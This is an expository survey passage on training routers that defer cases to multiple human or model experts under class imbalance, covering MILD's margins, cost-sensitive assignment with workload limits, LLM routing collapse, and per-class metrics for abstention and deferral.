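In *Two-Stage Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, Mao, Mohri and colleagues (2023) first train the predictor with an ordinary loss such as cross-entropy, and then train the router. This second stage leaves the existing models unchanged, as post-hoc deferral to a single expert does.

Choosing expert k for an input x with true label y has the cost

c_k(x, y) = [expert k is wrong] + β_k,

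where the bracket is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and β_k is a fee for using the expert. The router computes a score f(x, k) for each expert and picks the highest. The ideal router picks the expert with the lowest expected cost, which extends the rule for a single expert.

The cost jumps whenever the router switches experts, so training needs a smoother loss. Cortes and colleagues first rewrite the problem as classification, with experts in place of classes. They give each expert a reward equal to the sum of the other experts' costs, and penalise the router by the total reward of the experts it does not pick. Suppose there are three experts and no fees, and only the first expert is right. The costs are 0, 1 and 1, so the rewards are 2, 1 and 1. The penalty is 2 for picking the first expert and 3 for picking either of the others, and the difference of 1 is the cost of the error. The penalty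 always equals the cost plus an amount that does not depend on the router's choice, so minimising one minimises the other. A softmax loss weighted by the rewards can therefore train the router.

A router learns a prior over experts from how often each one is the best choice in its training data. Suppose the best expert for each case earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, and that the first expert is best in 820 of 1,000 training cases, the second in 130 and the third in 50. The router prefers the third expert to the first only if the evidence in the input favours the third by more than 820/50, or 16.4 to 1. If the router cannot extract evidence that strong from any input, it never uses the third expert.

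Garg and Sagtani (2026), in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, observed such a collapse. They trained three routers to pick the cheapest of four Gemma 4 language models that could handle a query. The smallest model was the correct choice for 79.3% of the queries. All three routers picked it almost every time, and their accuracy was between 79.3% and 79.4%. A router trained on random features or shuffled labels behaved the same way.

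Giving the four choices equal total weight in training made the router use all four models, but its accuracy fell to 41.6%. Averaged equally over the four choices, it picked the right model only 31% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, which is weak support for Garg and Sagtani's conclusion that the task is learnable. The router's inputs, such as the length and punctuation of the query, probably contained little information about which model was needed. If so, always picking the choice that is most often right is close to the best the router can do, and changing the loss cannot supply the missing information.

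### A separate margin for each expert

Cortes and colleagues call their method MILD, for margin-based imbalanced learning to defer. Its loss for one case is

Σ_k reward_k × log Σ_j exp((f(x, j) − f(x, k)) / ρ_k),

where both sums run over all the experts and ρ_k is a positive number, the margin for expert k. Equal margins give an ordinary weighted softmax loss. MILD instead makes ρ_k roughly proportional to the cube root of m_k, the number of training cases in which expert k is the right choice.

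For 820, 130 and 50 cases, the cube roots are 9.36, 5.07 and 3.68. Dividing each by their sum gives margins of about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. The first expert is the right choice 16 times as often as the third, but its margin is only about 2.5 times as large.

The cube root comes from an upper bound on the router's expected loss. The bound adds the training loss to a term for the risk of overfitting, which grows with

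√(Σ_k m_k / ρ_k²).

The cube-root rule minimizes this term if the sum of the margins is fixed and the feature vectors for all experts have similar lengths. In the example, the term is 19% smaller than with equal margins. The derivation leaves out the effect of the margins on the training loss, so Cortes and colleagues use the rule as a starting point and tune the margins around it.

A smaller margin magnifies differences between scores. The table gives the penalty per unit of reward when there are two experts and one is the right choice.

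| Score of the right expert minus its rival's | Penalty with ρ = 0.52 (common expert) | Penalty with ρ = 0.20 (rare expert) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.06 | 5.01 |
| −0.5 | 1.29 | 2.58 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| +0.5 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| +1 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

When the right expert's score trails by one point, the penalty is more than twice as large if that expert is the rare one. When the scores are tied, the penalties are equal, but raising the right expert's score reduces the penalty 2.6 times as fast for the rare expert as for the common one. Training therefore makes larger corrections for mistakes on the few cases that need the rare expert, and stops correcting sooner once that expert is ahead.

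LDAM, a 2019 loss for imbalanced classification, sets larger margins for rarer classes and treats all errors alike. MILD instead counts how often each expert is the right choice, regardless of the label. Its rewards also reflect the difference in cost between experts, so a query on which two experts have the same cost favours neither of them, while a large difference has a large influence.

### When the margins change the decision

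With two experts, one can work out exactly which expert MILD's loss favours. Let p_k be expert k's share of the expected reward for an input. Setting the slope of the loss to zero at equal scores shows that the rare expert wins when

p_rare / ρ_rare > p_common / ρ_common.

In the example, this lowers the evidence required to choose the third expert over the first from 16.4:1 to about 6.5:1. Full logit adjustment, applied to experts instead of classes, would lower it to 1:1. On a logarithmic scale, MILD makes a third of that correction.

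The correction can also make the router choose wrongly. If the evidence favours the third expert by 10 to 1, the probability that this expert is the better choice is still only 10/26.4, or 38%. A router with an accurate estimate of this probability should pick the first expert, but MILD's loss is lowest when it picks the third. Unequal margins help when limited data make the router underestimate the rare expert, but hurt when its estimates are already accurate.

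This example, which has unequal margins, contradicts a theorem in the same paper. Cortes and colleagues state that for any positive margins, the router's expected cost approaches the best possible as its training loss approaches its minimum. Their proof changes two experts' scores and assumes that certain sums of exponentials stay the same, which is true when every margin is 1 but not in general. Without the theorem, the case for MILD depends on the overfitting bound and the experiments.

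### Tests on images

The main comparison is with TDEF, Mao and colleagues' training method. In the image experiments, each expert covers a share of the classes, so the imbalance between experts comes from the labels. In the first set-up, three experts cover 70%, 20% and 10% of the classes. The simulated experts are always right on their own classes and guess on the rest. The trained experts are networks that learned from all the training images in their own classes and 1% of those in the others.

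The table gives results from this set-up when only errors are penalized. SVHN is a collection of house-number photographs, and Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes of everyday objects.

| Dataset and experts | TDEF: share sent to each expert | TDEF error | MILD: share sent to each expert | MILD error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, simulated | 71%, 19%, 10% | 5.2% | 70%, 20%, 10% | 4.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet, simulated | 72%, 28%, 0.04% | 34.9% | 71%, 19%, 10% | 33.7% |
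| CIFAR-100, trained | 88%, 7%, 5% | 43.7% | 77%, 13%, 10% | 42.7% |
| SVHN, trained | 52%, 27%, 21% | 7.5% | 77%, 17%, 5% | 5.8% |

MILD had a lower average loss than TDEF in all 42 comparisons, which covered three set-ups, two kinds of expert and two kinds of cost. The gains were often about one percentage point. They did not always come from correcting overuse of the main expert. On SVHN with trained experts, TDEF sent that expert only 52% of the images, and MILD improved the result by sending it more.

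The Tiny ImageNet result also shows that the share of images sent to each expert is a poor measure of how well the router works. TDEF almost never used the third expert, so it must have mislabelled about 99% of the images in that expert's classes, which make up a tenth of the test set. Sending exactly those images to the third expert, and changing nothing else, would have cut the total error by nearly ten points. MILD sent the third expert the right number of images, but the error fell by only 1.2 points. The router must have sent it many of the wrong images or made more mistakes elsewhere.

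A harsher test used two experts, one for 90% of the classes and one for 10%. On CIFAR-100, TDEF sent 98.4% of the images to the first expert and had an error of 8.8%, while MILD sent 91.6% and had an error of 1.9%. Cortes and colleagues describe both experts as trained, but MILD had an error of 42.7% on the same dataset with three experts trained in the same way. The two MILD results are hard to reconcile, so the size of its gain over TDEF here is doubtful.

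All of these tests divide the classes of standard datasets among the experts. None uses a long-tailed version such as CIFAR-100-LT, in which a rarely needed expert would also have very few training images for its classes.

### Tests on language models

In the language-model test, the imbalance comes from differences in the models' ability. Cortes and colleagues used three Qwen 2.5 models, with 7, 1.5 and 0.5 billion parameters, to answer high-school mathematics and world history questions from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. The router was a small language model fine-tuned on 4,000 questions. The spreads in the table are standard deviations over five runs.

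| Cost | Method | 7B | 1.5B | 0.5B | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error only | ideal choice | 82.2% | 12.8% | 5.0% | not given |
| Error only | TDEF | 99.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.438 ± 0.080 |
| Error only | MILD | 83.3% | 10.4% | 6.2% | 0.425 ± 0.080 |
| Error and fee | ideal choice | 31.2% | 12.0% | 56.8% | not given |
| Error and fee | TDEF | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.928 ± 0.030 |
| Error and fee | MILD | 17.9% | 8.3% | 73.8% | 0.813 ± 0.040 |

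With error as the only cost, MILD matched the ideal shares closely, but its loss was only 0.013 lower than TDEF's, far less than the losses' spread of 0.080. MILD sent 163 fewer of every 1,000 questions to the largest model than TDEF did, but made only 13 fewer errors. On many of those questions, the models may have been equally right or wrong, in which case the choice made no difference. TDEF's collapse onto the largest model therefore did almost no harm in this setting.

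With fees of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.1 for the three models, MILD had a clearly lower loss than TDEF, by about three times the spread. Its loss was also lower than that of ordinary cross-entropy (0.985), cross-entropy weighted by how often each expert is best (0.942) and LDAM adapted to experts (0.915). MILD's loss was 0.884 with equal margins, 0.822 with untuned cube-root margins and 0.813 with tuned margins, so more than a third of its advantage over TDEF did not depend on unequal margins.

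However, the reported gain is larger than the stated fees allow. Using the smallest model costs 1.1 when it is wrong. A correct answer from the largest model costs 1.0, so switching to it saves at most 0.1, while switching to the middle model saves at most 0.5. Even if MILD made every switch correctly, its routing shares would save only 0.059 compared with always using the smallest model. An ideal router would save 0.091, but the reported saving is 0.115. Either the costs in the experiment differed from the description or some of the figures are wrong, so the experiment needs repeating before anyone relies on the size of the gain.

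The choice of baseline also limits the comparison. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2025) had already introduced newer two-stage deferral losses with stronger guarantees, but Cortes and colleagues did not test MILD against them.

### Collapse onto the strongest model

A router can also send nearly all queries to an expert that is rarely the right choice. Lai, Chen and Ye (2026), in *When LLM Routers Overpay*, studied routers that choose among 11 language models under a spending limit. As the limit rose, several routers sent almost every query to GPT-4, the strongest and most expensive model. An ideal router that chose the cheapest model when answers were equally good would have used GPT-4 for fewer than 20% of the queries.

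Lai and colleagues trace the problem to ties. On 94.7% of the test queries, models with different prices gave equally good answers. The routers had learned that expensive models are better on average, and this decided the ties. Three kinds of router preferred the expensive model in 79% to 98% of such comparisons. When Lai and colleagues removed each model's average score, leaving only the part that varied with the query, the figure fell to between 46% and 49%. How often each model is the right choice cannot explain the problem, because that would push the router away from GPT-4.

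Removing the averages often led to worse answers, because a model's general ability is useful information. The paper's method, EquiRouter, keeps this information and trains the router to prefer the cheaper model only when the answers are about equally good. The fees in two-stage deferral serve the same purpose. A developer should therefore check whether the costs distinguish equally accurate experts before changing the margins.

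Another option is to use fewer experts. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026) finds that routers often send most queries from one data source to the same model, regardless of difficulty. It also finds that three models, and usually two, are enough to come close to the best accuracy that routing by difficulty can achieve. A company can drop a language model that adds little, but a hospital has less freedom to drop its only specialist in a rare disease, even if that specialist is the right choice for only one case in a thousand.

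### Lower average cost and rare classes

MILD is designed to lower the average cost over all cases, which does not ensure fewer errors on rare classes. Suppose a clinic's second doctor is better at reading blurred photographs. A new router sends that doctor 100 more of them, which corrects 30 errors on moles but causes 5 more tumours to be missed. Total errors fall by 25, and the rarely used doctor gets more work, but patients with tumours are worse off.

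The clinic can prevent this by counting a missed tumour as ten errors, since the cost c_k may depend on the true label. The same change then adds 50 to the total cost and removes 30, so the router should not make it. The clinic still has to judge how serious each mistake is, because margins set by how often each expert is needed don't account for that.

### Unequal costs and limited working hours

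*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) combines unequal penalties for errors with limits on how many cases each expert can handle. The experiments use one million synthetic bank account applications, generated from anonymised real ones. Only 1.1% are fraudulent. The penalty is 1 for a missed fraud and λ for a wrongly rejected customer. The main value of λ is 0.057, which makes a missed fraud as bad as about 18 wrong rejections. The experiments also test λ at a fifth of this value and at five times it.

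An alert model first flags suspicious applications, and only those reach the router. Depending on the threshold, the model also flags either 5% or 15% of legitimate applications. About 16% of flagged applications are fraudulent at the stricter threshold and 7.5% at the looser one, as inferred from the cost of rejecting all of them. The analysts therefore see fraud much more often than it occurs among all applications. The comparison excludes frauds that the alert model misses.

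The team consists of a classifier and nine simulated analysts, whose chances of error depend on the application and on the alert model's score. In the training data, only one randomly chosen analyst decides each alert, and each analyst makes about 2,900 decisions. But MILD requires data on how every expert would perform on every training case. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) reduces this requirement by querying fewer experts during training.

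The method of Alves and colleagues, DeCCaF, has three parts:

1. A classifier estimates the probability of fraud.
2. A second model takes the application and the analyst's identity, and estimates the probability that this analyst will be right. One model covers the whole team, so it can learn from patterns that analysts share.
3. For each batch, such as a day's alerts, a solver finds the assignment with the highest total probability of correct decisions, given how many cases each analyst can take.

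The third step matters because sending each case to its best available analyst can waste that analyst's time. Suppose Ana is right on the first alert with probability 0.95 and on the second with probability 0.90, while Ben's probabilities are 0.90 and 0.60. Each can take one alert. If Ana takes the first and Ben takes the second, the expected number of errors is 0.45. If they swap, it is 0.20.

To account for costs, Alves and colleagues weight frauds by 1 and legitimate applications by λ when they train both models. This weighting leads to the right choice for a single case, but not necessarily for a batch. At λ = 0.057, an alert with a 50% chance of fraud has an expected weight of 0.53, and one with a 2% chance has an expected weight of 0.076. Raising the weighted probability of a correct decision by ten points saves seven times as much on the first alert, but the solver counts both improvements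 equally. Multiplying each probability by the alert's expected weight would correct this.

The table gives the cost per 100 alerts, where one missed fraud has a cost of 1. The strongest baseline trains a separate model for each analyst and sends each alert to the highest-scoring analyst who still has capacity.

| Legitimate applications flagged | λ | Reject all | Classifier alone | Random assignment | Separate models | DeCCaF |
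|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0114 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 0.057 | 4.79 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 0.285 | 23.95 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |
| 15% | 0.0114 | 1.05 | 1.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 15% | 0.057 | 5.27 | 4.01 | 3.5 | 3.55 | 3.19 |
| 15% | 0.285 | 26.36 | 6.93 | 6.0 | 5.23 | 4.85 |

Alves and colleagues reported an average cost reduction of 8.4%. DeCCaF was significantly better than the separate models in five of the six scenarios. In the sixth, which had the stricter threshold and the lowest λ, it did no better than random assignment. At that value of λ, neither method could predict which analyst decisions would be correct, so any gain had to come from choosing which alerts to leave to the classifier.

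Unlike this baseline, DeCCaF models the team jointly and assigns the whole batch at once, so we can't tell from the results how much each change contributed. The classifier also received only about a tenth of the alerts in the experiment, although it could handle all of them. This setup tests how well the method distributes work among analysts, but a bank would probably let the classifier decide more cases.

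A router can also distort the records managers use to judge analysts. If it sends the hardest alerts to the best analyst, that person's measured accuracy will fall. Alves and colleagues suggest occasionally giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, which would allow fair comparisons and provide new training data as analysts' skills change.

### Queues and learning on the job

The fees in two-stage deferral can discourage heavy use of an expert on average, but they do not adjust for holidays or shift changes. DeCCaF takes the available hours as an input for each batch, so a staffing change requires no retraining, but it still learns the analysts' strengths from past records. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) presents a method that learns which expert suits which task while the system is in use, subject to a long-run limit on each expert's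 workload.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) adds a queue, where a deferred case waits until an expert is free. The penalty for deferring covers both the review and the wait, so it depends on how busy the experts are. A case worth deferring when the queue is empty may not be worth deferring when fifty others are waiting.

In this setting, the system learns the true label only after an expert has reviewed the case, which is a particular problem for rare classes. If the classifier confidently gives tail cases a head label and never defers them, the system receives no labels that would reveal the mistake. The ten tail cases in region A of the three-region example would stay hidden unless the system also sent the experts some cases it was confident about.

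## Measuring abstention and deferral on rare classes

The ten tail cases in region A barely affect the usual measure of a selective classifier, the area under its risk-coverage curve (AURC). As the confidence threshold rises in the three-region example, the error on accepted cases falls from 4.0% at full coverage to 1.1% at 90% coverage and then stays there. The AURC is about 0.013, which looks excellent even though the classifier mislabels every tail case it accepts at any coverage of 97% or less.

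The ordinary curve does not depend on which classes the errors fall in. If all 40 errors were on head cases, at the same confidences, the curve would be identical but the tail error would be zero.

### Balanced and worst-group curves

A balanced curve plots the average of the groups' error rates against coverage, and a worst-group curve plots the highest group error rate. In the three-region example, both rise where the ordinary curve falls.

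| Error on accepted cases | 100% coverage | 97% coverage | 90% coverage | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.0% | 3.1% | 1.1% | 0.013 |
| Balanced | 30.5% | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Worst-group | 60% | 100% | 100% | 0.99 |

Both curves still have overall coverage on the horizontal axis, so they don't show how many tail cases the system answers. Jones and colleagues therefore plot each group's coverage beneath its accuracy. At very low coverage, a system may accept no tail cases, which leaves the tail error undefined. Counting it as zero would reward the system for abstaining on every tail case.

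The area also depends on how a program handles the low-coverage end of the curve. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) describes an earlier program that sets the error to zero below the lowest coverage any threshold produces. In the three-region example, the 900 cases in region A all have the same confidence, so the lowest coverage is 90%, and the program would report an area of about 0.003 instead of 0.013. The paper proposes extending the error rate at the lowest coverage down to zero coverage instead.

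Some methods can't reach low coverage. Narasimhan and colleagues tried the full range of abstention penalties with the jointly trained networks, which never rejected more than 40% of cases on ImageNet-LT or 75% on iNaturalist. The area under the curve for these networks therefore either covers a shorter range or relies on an assumption about the missing part.

### Confident errors and the AUGRC

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) object in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that AURC gives too much weight to a few confident errors. Suppose a classifier ranks 1,000 cases by confidence and the answer it is most confident in is wrong. The error rate is then 100% when it accepts one case, at least 50% when it accepts two, and so on. This one error adds about 0.0075 to AURC, 11 times as much as an error at rank 500.

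Their alternative is the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AUGRC). It replaces the error on accepted cases with accepted errors as a share of all cases, P(wrong and accepted). An error then adds 1/1,000 at every coverage that includes it, so the top-ranked error counts only twice as much as one at rank 500. For ordinary error, the area is

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC_f) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½ × (1 − acc)².

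Here acc is the accuracy at full coverage, and AUROC_f is the probability that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. Only the second term remains when the ordering is perfect. Improving either accuracy or ordering always lowers AUGRC if the other stays the same.

AURC lacks this property. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, the method with the higher accuracy and the better confidence ordering had the worse AURC, because a few of its 446 errors were confident ones on ambiguous or mislabelled images. Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets, and switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of them.

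This correction doesn't by itself help with rare classes, and it may make matters worse, because tail errors tend to be confident and AUGRC gives confident errors less weight. In the three-region example, AUGRC is 0.007, and it too would be unchanged if all 40 errors fell on head cases.

However, AUGRC works with any error function, and Traub and colleagues point out that plain accuracy is unsuitable for imbalanced data. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) also recommends measures that allow different losses. One option is to weight each error by the inverse of its class's share. The curve then plots the share of each class's cases that the system accepts and mislabels, averaged over classes. These weights are fixed, so abstaining on one case doesn't change how much the other errors count. But abstaining can never raise this measure, even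 when the system withholds a correct answer, so comparisons between systems are fair only at the same coverage.

### Error on accepted cases and error of the whole system

Error on accepted cases applies to a patient whose diagnosis the system has accepted. For a patient who has just arrived at the clinic, the relevant measure is the probability that the final diagnosis will be wrong, which also depends on the expert's accuracy on deferred cases. In the three-region example, these two measures can differ greatly for the tail class.

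| Deferred cases | Tail cases accepted | Tail error on accepted cases | Tail error of the whole system, perfect expert | Same, if the expert misses 30% of tail cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 50 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| region C (30 cases) | 30 | 100% | 60% | 72% |
| regions B and C (100 cases) | 10 | 100% | 20% | 44% |

When the system defers regions B and C, it misdiagnoses every tail case it accepts, but 40 of the 50 tail cases reach the expert. If the expert is perfect, only the ten patients in region A get a wrong diagnosis, and the tail error of the whole system falls from 60% to 20%. Error on accepted cases therefore overstates the harm here. The tail error on accepted cases is also the same under a policy that defers only region C, which helps no tail patient.

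The benefit of deferral depends on the expert's accuracy. When the system defers regions B and C, its tail error is 20% plus 0.8 times the expert's error rate on the deferred tail cases. If the expert misses more than half of them, patients with the rare disease would be better off without deferral. A 30% miss rate is plausible, since the radiologists studied by Evans and colleagues missed that share of cancers in ordinary work. With such an expert, deferring region C alone does harm, because the classifier had already labelled the tail cases there correctly.

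Error on accepted cases can also make a system look better than it is. A system that answers only five of 50 tail cases, all correctly, has zero tail error on the cases it accepts. But if it sends the other 45 to this expert, who misses 13 or 14 of them, the tail error of the whole system is about 27%.

### What to report for each class group

Reporting four figures for each class group is enough to avoid these misreadings. The table gives them for the policy that defers regions B and C, assuming the expert is right on 95% of deferred head cases and 70% of deferred tail cases.

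| | Head | Tail |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 93.7% | 20% |
| Accepted errors as a share of all cases in the group | 0% | 20% |
| Expert accuracy on deferred cases | 95% | 70% |
| Error of the whole system | 0.3% | 44% |

The last row follows from the other three:

system error = accepted errors + (1 − coverage) × (1 − expert accuracy).

Dividing the second row by the first gives the error rate on accepted cases. Without deferral, the error rate is 1.1% for the head class and 60% for the tail class.

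An evaluation also has to break down the expert's accuracy by group. This expert is right on 85% of all 100 deferred cases, but using that average for the tail class would put the system's tail error at 32% instead of the actual 44%.

### The False Head Rate

With many classes, it also matters which wrong label a tail case receives. If a model confuses two rare skin cancers, the patient may still get a biopsy, but if it labels one of them an ordinary mole, the patient may be sent home. The False Head Rate measures the second kind of mistake as the share of tail cases that receive a head label.

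*Making Reliable and Flexible Decisions in Long-tailed Classification*, which introduced the measure, trains a group of networks to avoid such mistakes. It gives rare classes more weight in training and uses a utility matrix, which assigns a value to each combination of true class and decision and penalizes giving a tail case a head label. In the next table, the tail is the half of the classes with the fewest examples.

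| Dataset | Ordinary cross-entropy | Best competing method | The study's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT | 37.9% | 17.8% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-100-LT | 73.0% | 39.5% | 31.3% |
| ImageNet-LT | 12.8% | 11.4% | 9.7% |
| DermaMNIST | 52.7% | 38.1% | 35.6% |

Only a small part of the gain comes from the penalty. With the last quarter of the CIFAR-100-LT classes as the tail, the rate was 45.5% for ordinary training, 18.6% for the new method without the penalty and 15.4% with it. The penalty barely reduced accuracy.

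The study also reports results with three quarters of the classes as the tail, but some of these can't be right. It reports that ordinary training on CIFAR-100-LT gave head labels to 91.3% of tail images. Even if every other label were correct, accuracy on the balanced test set would be at most 31.5%, but the study reports 38.8%.

A classifier that gave every case a tail label would have a False Head Rate of zero, so the rate is useful only alongside head accuracy. The experiments don't include abstention. For a system that can abstain, the natural extension is to count only accepted cases in the numerator and keep all tail cases in the denominator.

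Errors with the same wrong label can also differ in seriousness. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (Kang and Mussmann, 2026) weights each error by how clear-cut the case is, for example by how strongly annotators agreed. Under its formula, an error on a case with a 10–0 vote counts about seven times as much as one on a case with a 6–4 vote. A classifier of toxic comments had an error rate of 5.3% but a weighted error of only 1.8%, so most of its mistakes were on borderline comments. One could compute the weighted error for each class, but annotators may disagree about a rare disease only because few of them know it. Errors on the cases that most need a specialist would then get too little weight.

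### The selective-classification gap

Rabanser and Papernot compare a selective classifier with the perfect ordering, which accepts all the correct answers first. If accuracy at full coverage is a and coverage is c, the ideal accuracy on accepted cases is 1 when c is at most a, and a/c otherwise. The selective-classification gap is the ideal accuracy minus the actual accuracy. They bound this gap by a sum of five terms. None of the terms is specific to class imbalance, so the last column is an inference from how imbalance affects classifiers.

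| Term | What it covers | Likely effect of imbalance |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes noise | ambiguity that no classifier could resolve | small on average, but can be large within the tail |
| Approximation error | the classifier's distance from the best possible one | larger where training examples are scarce |
| Ranking error | accepting answers that are less likely to be right than some deferred ones | larger if confidence is unreliable for tail cases |
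| Statistical noise | chance variation in a finite test set | largest for tail estimates |
| Optimisation error and shift | imperfect training, and changes in the data | larger if class proportions change after training |

Scarce examples therefore do harm mainly by increasing approximation and ranking error. The class prior alone increases neither as long as the class proportions stay the same, because the classifier that minimizes ordinary error should use the prior.

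A small overall gap doesn't rule out a large gap on the tail class. At 90% coverage in the three-region example, the ideal accuracy is 100% and the actual accuracy is 98.9%, so the gap is 1.1 points, all of it Bayes noise. On the tail class alone, the classifier labels 40% of cases correctly and accepts 20%. With an ideal ordering, every accepted tail case would be right, but every one is wrong, so the gap is 100 points. The scores order the 50 tail cases as badly as possible even though they order the full set of 1,000 as well as possible. Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge that their bound assumes equal costs for all errors and would need to be generalised for costs that depend on the class.

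In their experiments on the balanced CIFAR-100, more capable networks had smaller gaps, and averaging five networks reduced the gap more than the other methods they compared. They summarised the gap by its area over all coverage levels. Traub and colleagues criticise this measure because, like AURC, it is sensitive to confident errors. The main experiments did not use long-tailed data, so the relative sizes of the five terms on such data have not been measured.

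### Few test cases in the tail

Suppose a test set contains 20 cases of a tail class and the classifier's true error on the class is 40%. The standard error of the measured rate is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 20) = 0.11,

or 11 percentage points. A measured error of 20% or 60% would not be surprising. Deferral makes this worse because fewer cases remain. If the true error on accepted cases stays at 40%, the standard error is 15 points with ten accepted cases and 22 points with five. Even if the classifier labels all ten accepted cases correctly, the true error could plausibly be as high as 26%.

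The share of all tail cases that the system accepts and gets wrong is more stable, because the denominator stays at 20. If the true share is 20%, the estimate has a standard error of 9 points, however many cases the system defers.

Reducing the standard error from 11 points to 2.5 would take about 380 tail cases. If the class makes up 1% of patients, a random sample would have to contain about 38,000 people. Pooling classes reduces the number of examples needed from each one. The CIFAR-100-LT test set of Narasimhan and colleagues has about 80 images per class, which gives a standard error of 5.5 points for one class but only 1 point for the 30 tail classes together. However, the pooled figure can hide a class on which the model fails.

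Picking out the class with the highest measured error tends to overstate that class's true error. If 30 classes all have a true error of 40% and 20 test cases each, the highest measured error will typically be a little over 60%. A study that reports the worst of many small classes should therefore check the result on fresh data.

Traub and colleagues tested how stable their rankings were by resampling the test set 500 times with replacement. Resampling each class separately would show how much a result on a rare class depends on a few cases, but it cannot make up for kinds of cases missing from the test set.

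### Balanced test sets and natural proportions

A test set with natural proportions shows how many errors and referrals a clinic should expect. A balanced test set shows how well the system performs when every class counts equally, and it measures performance on rare classes more precisely for the same total number of cases. The table applies the classifier from the three-region example to 1,000 cases from each kind of test set.

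| | Natural (950 head, 50 tail) | Balanced (500 head, 500 tail) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall error without deferral | 4.0% | 30.5% |
| Share of cases deferred at a 70% threshold | 3.0% | 20.5% |
| Tail error without deferral | 60% | 60% |
| Standard error of the tail error | 6.9 points | 2.2 points |

The tail error is the same in both, but the referral rate differs. A team that used the balanced set to choose a threshold for deferring 10% of cases would defer about half of region C. Those cases make up only 1.5% of patients in the clinic, so most of the specialist's time would go unused.

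A clinic can get both answers from a balanced test set by measuring each class separately and then weighting the results by its own case mix. Here, 95% of the head error of 1.05% plus 5% of the tail error of 60% gives the natural error of 4.0%. Narasimhan and colleagues reweight their balanced test images in a similar way. The method assumes that cases within each class look the same in the test set as in the clinic. If the extra tail cases come from a specialist hospital, where the disease is often more advanced, the classifier may do better on them than on the clinic's own tail cases.

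Reweighting doesn't work for the expert because the expert's error rates within each class can change with the case mix, as they did for the radiologists studied by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues. The clinic has to measure these rates on its own deferral queue, even if it takes months for enough rare cases to arrive.
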